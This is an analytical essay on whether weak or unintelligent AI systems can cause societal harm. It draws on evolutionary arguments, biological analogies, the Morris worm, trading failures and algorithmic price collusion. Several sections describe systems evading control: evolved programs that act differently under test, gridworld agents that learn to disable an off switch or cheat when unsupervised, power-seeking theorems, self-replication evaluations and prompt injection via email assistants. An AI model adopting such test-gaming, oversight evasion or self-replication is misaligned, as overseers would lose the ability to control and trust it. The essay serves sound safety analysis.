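AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so once AI systems start to evolve, an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute. That assumes the replicator could keep growing, but software needs chips and electricity, which people supply. The paper itself lists self-maintenance as something AI systems cannot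 yet do, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

Their point about control is stronger. Imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose ten million copies of a program are loose and ten of them happen to be immune to the clean-up tool. Each clean-up removes 99.9% of the others, and every survivor leaves 100 copies before the next one. After three clean-ups, about 99.9% of the remaining copies are immune.

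| | Ordinary copies | Immune copies | Immune share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | about 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| After one clean-up | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After two | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After three | 100 | 100,000 | 99.9% |

By the third clean-up the tool is almost useless. If no copy had been immune, the same three clean-ups would have left only about 100 copies, and a few more would have removed the rest. The danger therefore comes from inherited variation as well as from copying. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses lack a source of variation.

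### Danger defined by impact

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger define a dangerous kind of AI system without referring to intelligence. They call a system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and if humanity could not stop the process. They suggest that any one of three abilities might be enough: the ability to run and develop technology without people, very fast replication, or social skill.

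Cyanobacteria, the microbes that began releasing oxygen by photosynthesis, did something like this without any intelligence. They changed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to the life that was there before. Müller and colleagues also use this example, according to The Brighter Side of News. However, the change took an extremely long time, and nobody was there to resist it.

The definition helps people say what they want to avoid, but it gives a regulator nothing to measure before deployment. Whether a process is unstoppable also depends on who is trying to stop it. A program that a prepared country could remove in a day might be permanent in a country where nobody knows which machines it runs on.

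### Dogs, cattle and chess programs

The main critics of the evolutionary argument, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, wrote *The Selfish Machine?* in answer to Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). By their account, Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the difference. He argues that AI development in a competitive market meets all three, because there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects it to produce selfish AIs.

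Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but not the conclusion. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and that AI systems are domesticated because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision.

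They add that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Their argument is about whether selfishness would arise against the breeders' wishes, so it does not cover misuse.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cattle or maize escape human control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Nobody has bred an animal cleverer than its breeder, so farming cannot show whether people would stay in control of one.

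Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, responds with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control than earlier programs were. He argues that a desire for dominance does not come with cognitive ability and must be programmed or produced by thousands of generations of blind selection. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

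The chess example shows that skill alone does not create a wish to escape. But chess programs are a special case, because they have no information about the people who could switch them off. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. A better test would be a general-purpose system that has information that its developers may replace it.

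### When the breeders have bad aims or bad tests

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone controls the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, hobbyists, customers and criminals can modify it and pass their versions on. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for obedience, but a platform that uses its model may select for keeping users engaged, and an attacker for getting past filters.

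Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops this way, and their different tastes made it less likely that all the varieties would end up alike. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, he says, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes to be addictive.

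That is a reasonable answer to the claim that evolution is to blame, but it doesn't help show that weak systems are safe. WHO estimates that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, over a hundred times as many as rabies, yet a cigarette has no intelligence and cannot copy itself. Whether a dangerous trait came from evolution or from a company's marketing makes no difference to the claim that systems below some threshold of intelligence are safe.

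Breeding can also go wrong when the breeders mean well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. A variant that fails disastrously on one task in 100,000 has a 99% chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks, but it will fail about 100 times over ten million tasks in use.

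A mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, shows why faster breeding does not correct a bad test. Individuals choose between two actions, and the environment determines at random which of them succeeds for everyone. If action A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose A. If a share f choose it instead, the lineage loses this much growth per generation, measured in logarithms:

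p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 0.9 but the developers' test wrongly rewards 0.6. A lineage that matches the test perfectly loses about 0.23 in log growth per generation, so each generation typically leaves it about 20% smaller than the right behaviour would have. Lo and Zhao find that agents that generate and test more variants of themselves reach the wrong target sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection acting on real results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. The model covers only lost growth, so it can't be used to estimate how dangerous a badly bred AI would be.

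### If some systems escaped

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race to follow, with neither side winning permanently. Defenders have been fighting computer viruses for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

A society can survive an arms race and still suffer enormous harm from it. The contest between antibiotics and bacteria is the kind of arms race Boudry has in mind, and a large study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to resistant infections. Malaria has also done great harm without ever coming close to ending humanity. Boudry's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction than to accept the threshold claim.

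Boudry is more persuasive when he argues that a dangerous replicator is far off. Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objects that the pandemic coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison. They meant that people had known how such diseases could emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They also cite recent experiments in which language models copied themselves.

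Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms because a system can pass on what it has learned, borrow working code from others and improve itself by design. Lo and Zhao's model supports part of this. In the model, natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour when it starts out rare, and inherited learning prevents this delay.

But these shortcuts are in tension with the claim that intelligence is unnecessary, because a system has to understand something about design to improve itself by design. A very simple program would have to rely on random changes, most of which would break it, as most random edits break software. So the systems that could evolve fastest are also fairly capable, and the weakest systems would get the least help from these shortcuts. The weakest systems could still evolve if they reproduced quickly and in large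 enough numbers.

### Precaution and a test for evolvability

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle because nobody can say how close the danger is. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people must plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

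This goes further than the declaration, which calls for cost-effective measures. Planning for the worst case gives no way of deciding how much to spend or which useful systems to give up. The disagreement is narrower in practice, because Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban self-replicating AI agents outright. Such a ban would have little downside as long as hardly anyone needs an agent that copies itself unsupervised. The appeal to precaution matters more for expensive measures, such as the licensing and staged releases that The Brighter Side of News lists among the paper's proposals.

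A regulator would also need to know which systems to restrict. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers assess the whole system around a model for five properties. The table applies this assessment to the rabies virus and to a typical coding agent that keeps notes between jobs.

| Property | Rabies virus | Coding agent with notes |
|---|---|---|
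| Makes new instances by itself | Yes, inside a host's cells | Usually not, because the operator starts each one |
| Passes on traits | Yes, through its genome | Yes, if new instances load the old notes and tools |
| Produces variation | Yes, through copying errors | Yes, by rewriting its notes and tools |
| Undergoes selection | Yes, because some strains spread better | Yes, if users keep the versions that work best |
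| Has access to an environment | Yes, through bites | Yes, through a browser or a command line |

Four of the five properties are ordinary features of a useful agent, so a great deal depends on the fifth, the ability to make new instances by itself. Rana and Singh would allow release only under strict conditions. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, every variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and developers would record each variant's ancestry. They do not say how much of each property is too much. But most of their conditions concern affordances, which a developer can check more easily than a system's intelligence.

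### What does the harm in living things

Rabies is a vivid example, but other organisms do harm by different means, and AI systems share some of these means but not others.

The WHO estimates that malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Mosquitoes carry the parasite that causes the disease, and it multiplies in the victim's body. A laboratory that studied only an uninfected mosquito would find nothing worse than an itchy bite. AI systems can already be carriers in a similar way. An email assistant that reads messages and writes replies could pass on harmful instructions hidden in a message, even if the assistant has no harmful tendencies of its own. How far the instructions spread would depend on how many other assistants followed them.

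Locusts do harm through their numbers. A desert locust eats about two grams of vegetation a day. A swarm of one square kilometre can hold 40 million locusts, which together eat 80 tonnes a day, about as much food as 35,000 people, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Crop losses from the West African outbreak of 2003 to 2005 are commonly estimated at $2.5 billion. In most years, locusts live apart and do little damage. They swarm when rain and new vegetation bring them together, without any locust planning it. Testing one caged locust would therefore not reveal the danger.

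AI operators can supply such numbers themselves, as Karnofsky's estimate of copies showed. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of evolving robots, similarly argues that robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm because of their bodies, and that cooperation in large numbers could matter more than individual ability, as it does with ants and wasps. Locusts fall short of a societal catastrophe by Buhl and colleagues' financial measure, though. They mention hundreds of billions of dollars, and $2.5 billion is about a hundredth of that.

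Invasive species cost far more. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, estimated in 2023 that they cost the world more than $423 billion a year and had played a part in 60% of recorded extinctions. These totals cover more than 3,500 harmful species, at an average of about $120 million a year each, so most would not count as a catastrophe individually.

They do harm because they breed in a place where little keeps them in check. In 1935, Australian scientists released about a hundred cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little about the beetles, but they spread across much of northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. The arithmetic depends on R, the average number of surviving offspring that each animal leaves:

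N = N₀ × Rⁿ

Here N₀ is the number at the start and n is the number of generations. If R is 2, a hundred toads become about 100,000 in ten generations. If R is 0.9, about 35 are left. The toad's intelligence does not appear in the formula, and the same species can have a different R in a different country.

New AI systems also enter places that have not adapted to them. Schools were unprepared when chatbots began to write essays. But a chatbot does not reproduce, and its developer can change or withdraw it. A downloadable model is closer to the toad because nobody can recall it, although it still spreads only when people copy it. People also carried most invasive species to new places, but the species then spread without help.

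The strength of the comparison therefore depends largely on independent replication. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to replace humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. That condition is sensible for replacing humanity but too strict for harm, since mosquitoes kill by spreading pathogens that replicate in people, and an operator can supply all the members of a swarm.

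### Most insects do no such harm

Biologists have named about a million species of insect, and only a small fraction are serious pests or carry disease, so an insect picked at random would almost never be a danger to society. Even among *Anopheles*, the group of mosquitoes that spreads malaria, only 30 to 40 of more than 400 species transmit it in nature. Many other insects are useful, and farming would suffer badly without the ones that pollinate crops.

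Malaria alone refutes the claim that every unintelligent thing is harmless. But such examples cannot show that a given weak AI system is likely to be dangerous, which would require knowing how often things of the same kind turn out to be harmful. IPBES's figures suggest that harm is much more common among organisms that are already breeding in a new environment. Of the about 37,000 established alien species it counts, nearly one in ten is known to do harm. This is a poor estimate for software, but it suggests that replication in a new place is a better warning sign than intelligence.

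Defenders of the threshold claim can reply that the rabies virus, though simple, is very capable at a few things and incapable of everything else. This is a better reply than pointing to harmless beetles. The virus can enter nerve cells, travel to the brain and get into the saliva because natural selection refined its ancestors over an enormous number of generations, whereas a small, newly written program has no such history.

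On this reading, the animal comparisons rule out a threshold based on general intelligence but still allow one based on a profile of abilities that includes replication and spread. Defenders of a threshold can accept that, but they could then no longer treat a low score on reasoning or science questions as showing that a system is safe, since a virus would score zero on them.

### What nobody could have read off an ape

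Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use an animal comparison to make nearly the opposite point. They are concerned about systems that become very intelligent, and they argue that nobody would recognise the dangerous level in advance. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's but otherwise very similar, and that the human brain has no extra part for being very smart. They say someone who examined only the brains would have had trouble telling which species would walk on the moon.

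The comparison partly supports the threshold claim. Chimpanzees have never come close to taking control of the planet, so they seem to fall below some threshold for this kind of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that anyone could find that threshold before crossing it.

An observer watching early humans might not have foreseen how powerful they would become. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time they were a fairly rare animal with stone tools. Their later power came from language, accumulated knowledge and growing numbers, as well as from their brains. An AI model could likewise become dangerous long after its release, without any change to the model.

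Developers can test what a system does, which gives them an advantage over someone who can only look at brains. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of puzzles to chimpanzees and to children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning from others. A tester who used only the first kind of problem would have missed that difference. Developers may therefore be able to detect the threshold if they know which abilities to test.

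It is also unclear how much we can infer about AI from the fourfold difference in size. Developers often release versions of one model that differ tenfold in size, and the larger version is usually better but not different in kind. This is some evidence that size alone does not cause a sudden jump in ability, at least within the range developers have tried.

People usually deal with uncertainty about a threshold by leaving a safety margin, but the history of human brains shows how hard it is to choose one. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of ours with a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's, lived for well over a million years without transforming the planet. A cautious observer might reasonably have concluded that one more doubling would be safe, but that doubling produced modern humans, who did transform the planet.

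## What simple programs and simple learning agents have done

Simple programs are more direct evidence than animals and viruses of what simple software might do to a society. They have been running on networked computers for decades, and some that are far less intelligent than an insect have caused serious trouble. If one of them has harmed a society as a whole, the threshold claim fails for almost any useful value of *c*.

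### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains how it worked. On each infected machine, the worm read public files to find other machines, then tried a few ways into them. It sent commands to a mail program that many sites had left in debugging mode. It sent another program more text than it had room for, which changed what that program did. It also tried lists of common words as passwords, and at some sites this quickly broke more than half of the passwords. Once the worm had a way in, a 99-line program fetched the rest of it, and the process started again.

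The worm could do little else. It ran on only two families of computer and did not destroy files. It did harm by reinfecting machines until some were running so many copies that they could do no other work. The US government's audit office, GAO (1989), reported that within hours the worm had infected up to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, each site spent between $200 and $53,000 on the clean-up. Mark Tyson of Tom's Hardware gives estimates of the total cost ranging from $100,000 to millions of dollars.

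Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures against the worm in less than 12 hours, and after two days most sites were clear. But some administrators had disconnected their machines from the network to protect them, which slowed the spread of the instructions for stopping the worm.

The worm apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. So the harm was limited partly by what Morris chose to put in the program, and a destructive version would not have had to be more sophisticated. In 2017, a worm called NotPetya spread through company networks and made the data on infected machines unrecoverable. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

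A program can also deceive people without social skills. The ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 arrived as an email attachment disguised as a love letter. When a victim opened it, the virus mailed itself to the victim's contacts, reusing the trick its author had devised. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) found that the virus affected most federal agencies.

### Two failures in the stock market

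Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the market regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong. Knight stopped using one part of the program in 2003 but left it on its servers. That part was supposed to count the shares traded and stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code.

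In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software used the same setting that had once activated the old code, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old code. That code kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had traded by mistake, which nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

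The program had no goals and learned nothing. It did so much damage because it was fast and had direct access to the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Human oversight did not work well at first. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that worked properly, and those servers began to run the old code too.

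The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 spread much further. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report on what happened. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on an index of American shares. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If V is that volume, the program's target for the next minute was

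0.09 × V

This rule could make a panic worse. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If frightened traders then doubled the volume to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though the extra trading didn't mean there were more buyers. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, relays a newspaper account that the program finished in 20 minutes a sale that would usually take five hours. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level.

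The fall spread because other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 of the futures contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

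It is less clear how much of this to blame on the selling program. Chilton (2010), one of the American regulators, said in a statement titled *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. Later studies disagree about how aggressively the program sold.

An equally simple program, an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange, helped to end the crash by pausing trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. Less than half an hour later, the futures were back to nearly their earlier price.

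### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

People noticed the worm and the trading failures because something had obviously broken. The harm is harder to notice when a program sets prices slightly too high.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. In the basic version, two firms repeatedly chose from 15 possible prices. Each program received only the prices from the previous round and kept a table with one number for each combination of those prices and its own next price, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. It had no other information about the market.

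The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. After choosing price p in situation s, a program updated the matching number in its table:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices p′ the program could choose next. The learning rate α sets how much each new result counts, and δ, which was 0.95, sets the weight given to future profits. The programs often tried prices at random at first, but did so less over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

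Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, π_N the profit under normal competition and π_M the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. The programs typically reached 70% to 90%. If competition would earn each firm $100 a day and a monopoly would earn each $150, the programs would earn $135 to $145. In one representative setting, the figure fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

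To find out how the programs kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both prices gradually went back up. This looks like a cartel that punishes cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the pattern and then tested the programs with learning switched off. They confirmed the high prices but attribute them to the programs never trying the price cuts that would be profitable, rather than to the threat of punishment.

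Even simpler methods can raise prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that use an incorrect model of the market to estimate customer demand from past sales, then choose the most profitable price. Suppose two shops ignore each other and happen to raise prices at the same time. Neither loses many customers, because the other shop is no cheaper. Each may wrongly conclude that its customers don't care much about price, and raise its price again.

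The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes, adoption raised margins only in markets with more than one station, which suggests that the software weakened competition. An early version of the Assad study estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28% if both stations adopted the software and did not change if only one did. But nobody outside the companies knew what algorithms the software used, so the study does not show that the stations' programs learned as the simulated ones did.

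Critics have good reasons to doubt that Calvano's result carries over to ordinary markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that there is little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites research in which high prices disappeared when the programs kept experimenting enough, and other work in which cooperation broke down when programs moved from training to a new market. The simulated programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years. Even at one every five minutes, they would take almost five years, and costs and customers would change in that time. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but cooperation might then break down when the program moved to the real market.

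Customers pay the same high price whichever explanation is right, but the dispute over the mechanism matters a great deal to regulators. In the United States, high prices that arise without an agreement between firms are generally legal, and a test for punishment could miss the cases that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe.

A small overcharge can also add up. German drivers buy more than 20 billion litres of petrol a year, so one extra cent per litre would cost them over €200 million. That is far from a catastrophe, but no exchange would pause trading because of it, and it could continue for years.

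### Organisms that played dead

Other simple systems have gone against their designers' intentions without anyone programming them to. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of this from researchers who evolve computer programs.

The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop the digital organisms he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again.

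Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied faster everywhere else. He then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The organisms responded by performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability q on each occasion. It passes one test with probability 1 − q and then benefits outside with probability q, so the chance of both is

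q(1 − q)

An organism's chance of passing the test and then performing the task in the normal environment is highest, at 25%, when it performs the task half the time. An organism that always performed the task would never pass, and one that never performed it would gain nothing by passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

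Selection favoured organisms that behaved differently during the test, even though they were unaware of being tested. A weak system can therefore give misleading test results without intending to deceive, although language models that underperform on tests raise further questions.

In another case, a program that was evolved to repair faulty software was scored on how well it matched target files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave every version a perfect score. In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory trying to store a board large enough to include the move.

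These stories show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions, and researchers were unlikely to submit stories about experiments that went as planned. The researchers fixed most of the problems once they found them, but in several cases they found the problem only because the results looked too good to be true.

### Failures on a grid

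*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) built this kind of failure into small worlds laid out like a chessboard, where it is easier to study. A learning agent moves from square to square and receives a reward it can see. The researchers also keep a safety score that the agent never sees, and in some of the worlds this score differs from the reward. They tested two learning agents that were advanced for the time, and neither solved the worlds satisfactorily.

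*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives scores for a world in which a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. If the agent pushes the box straight down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, it earns a reward of 45 and a safety score of 35. If it pushes the box sideways, which takes slightly longer, it earns 43 on both. An agent that learns only from the reward will push the box into the corner, because that earns two more points, even though its safety score is eight points lower.

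Another world has an off switch. On its way to the goal, the agent crosses a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the square. If the agent doesn't freeze, it earns 42 by the direct route and 38 with the detour. If x is what it earns when it freezes, pressing the button gives a higher average reward when

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × x < 38

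or when x is below 34. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so it earns much less than that. An agent can therefore learn to disable its off switch without knowing what an off switch is.

In a third world, a supervisor is present in some episodes and punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, so the visible reward favours the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. As with Ofria's organisms, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good behaviour at other times.

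The researchers designed these worlds to make the agents fail, and no agent could be expected to respect a score it never sees. The failures are therefore not a good measure of how dangerous simple agents are. But designers in the real world also leave things out of their instructions, usually by accident.

### A theorem about power

Whatever an agent's goal is, staying switched on and keeping its options open will usually help it reach that goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of this idea. Roughly, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy (the rule for what an agent does in each situation) for most possible reward functions is one that keeps more options open.

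Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it stays forever in state A, which we can think of as being switched off. If it goes right, it can choose between B and C and then stay there. We don't know the agent's reward function, so we treat the rewards of A, B and C as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best two-thirds of the time.

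The result does not depend on those particular random numbers. If a reward function makes A the best state, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best, and swapping those of A and C makes C the best. So for every function that favours going left, there are two that favour going right.

Turner and colleagues measure a state's "power" by how much reward an agent could get from it on average across many reward functions. In the example, the average is 1/2 for A and 2/3 for a choice between B and C. It would be 3/4 for a choice between three such states. Power in this sense is not the same as control over people. The best policy does not always lead to more of it, and in one small case in the paper, the action that leads to more power is less likely to be the best one.

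The theorem covers optimal policies, which earn as much reward as possible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later work on the same theory, extends the result to policies that fall only slightly short. The example shows why this extension is limited. A policy allowed to earn up to ε less than the best possible reward has to go right only if B or C beats A by more than ε.

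| Permitted shortfall ε | Must go right | Must go left | May go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

With a shortfall of 0.5, the reward function doesn't determine the agent's choice three-quarters of the time, and the choice then depends on how training went. Simple learners often fall far short of the best policy in complicated environments. Developers also do not pick reward functions at random, and a trained system may not pursue the reward used in its training. The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about very capable agents with badly chosen goals, but it can't be used to predict whether a given trained system will seek power.

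This slightly supports the case for a threshold. A simple agent can find the best policy in a tiny world and disable its off switch there, but it gains power only over a few squares on a grid. To do the same in the real world, it would have to understand its surroundings much better, or people would have to give it the controls.

### Whether the limits would hold for a catastrophe

People did give Knight's program the ability to trade, and the same faulty code would have harmed nobody on a computer with no connection to an exchange. In the worm and both trading failures, the harm depended on the program's speed, how many machines or markets it could reach, and what people had connected it to, but very little on its intelligence.

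None of these cases caused the hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that Buhl and colleagues count as a catastrophe. Knight lost less than $500 million, and NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage. But NotPetya significantly harmed large groups of people, which is enough to count as societal harm on the wider definition. Skilled people built NotPetya and chose to release it, but the threshold claim also covers misuse, so on this definition a program with hardly any intelligence is a counterexample to the claim.

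The harm in these cases was limited mostly by things other than the programs' simplicity, so the cases give little reason to think the claim holds even for catastrophes alone. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, its losses would have taken about a week to reach $100 billion, and it would have run out of money long before then. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The Morris worm left people's files intact, so they could clean their machines and carry on.

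A program connected to something more dangerous might not have such limits. Nobody can cancel a release of poisonous gas from a chemical plant, and a response that takes 45 minutes is too slow if most of the harm happens in the first ten. Engineers therefore fit such plants with independent safeguards. This is easier when the program is simple, because they can often work out in advance how it might fail. But somebody still has to install the safeguards. The law already required Knight to have controls against erroneous orders, and its controls were inadequate.

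The most serious known example is probably the Soviet satellite system that watched for American nuclear missiles. On 26 September 1983, it misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches and reported five incoming missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported it as real. The system had almost no intelligence, but its warnings informed a few people who had only minutes to decide whether to launch thousands of nuclear weapons.

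## Whether the missing abilities stay missing

The Morris worm copied itself across the internet in 1988 with hardly any intelligence, so a program can have one dangerous ability while being weak in every other way. This is a problem for the view that a human-level system is safe if it cannot replicate, modify itself or coordinate with other systems. Anyone who relies on that view has to know that the system lacks all three abilities and will not gain one from a better prompt, a new tool or contact with another system.

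### What the replication tests found

A language model is harder to copy than a computer worm. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 54 gigabytes, and a copy is useless on a computer without a powerful graphics processor. The system also has to install the software that runs the model and start the agent program that connects the model to its tools.

AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations that test the abilities an AI system needs to copy itself: getting its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there without people regaining control. In 2025, AISI tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only 9 in their hardest versions.

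Success at least once in ten tries is a generous standard. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which passes 50% once p is above 6.7%, or about one try in 15. That may be enough for installing software, because a failed installation costs little. It is less useful for fooling a bank's identity check, since the bank may close the account after the first bad attempt. All the models failed AISI's identity check completely, though AISI expected newer image generators to help with it.

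Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and stay in place. The tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

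An average score hides how unevenly a model performs on different parts of a task. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two parts, 50% at the third and 20% at the fourth, its average is 62.5%, but its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 8%.

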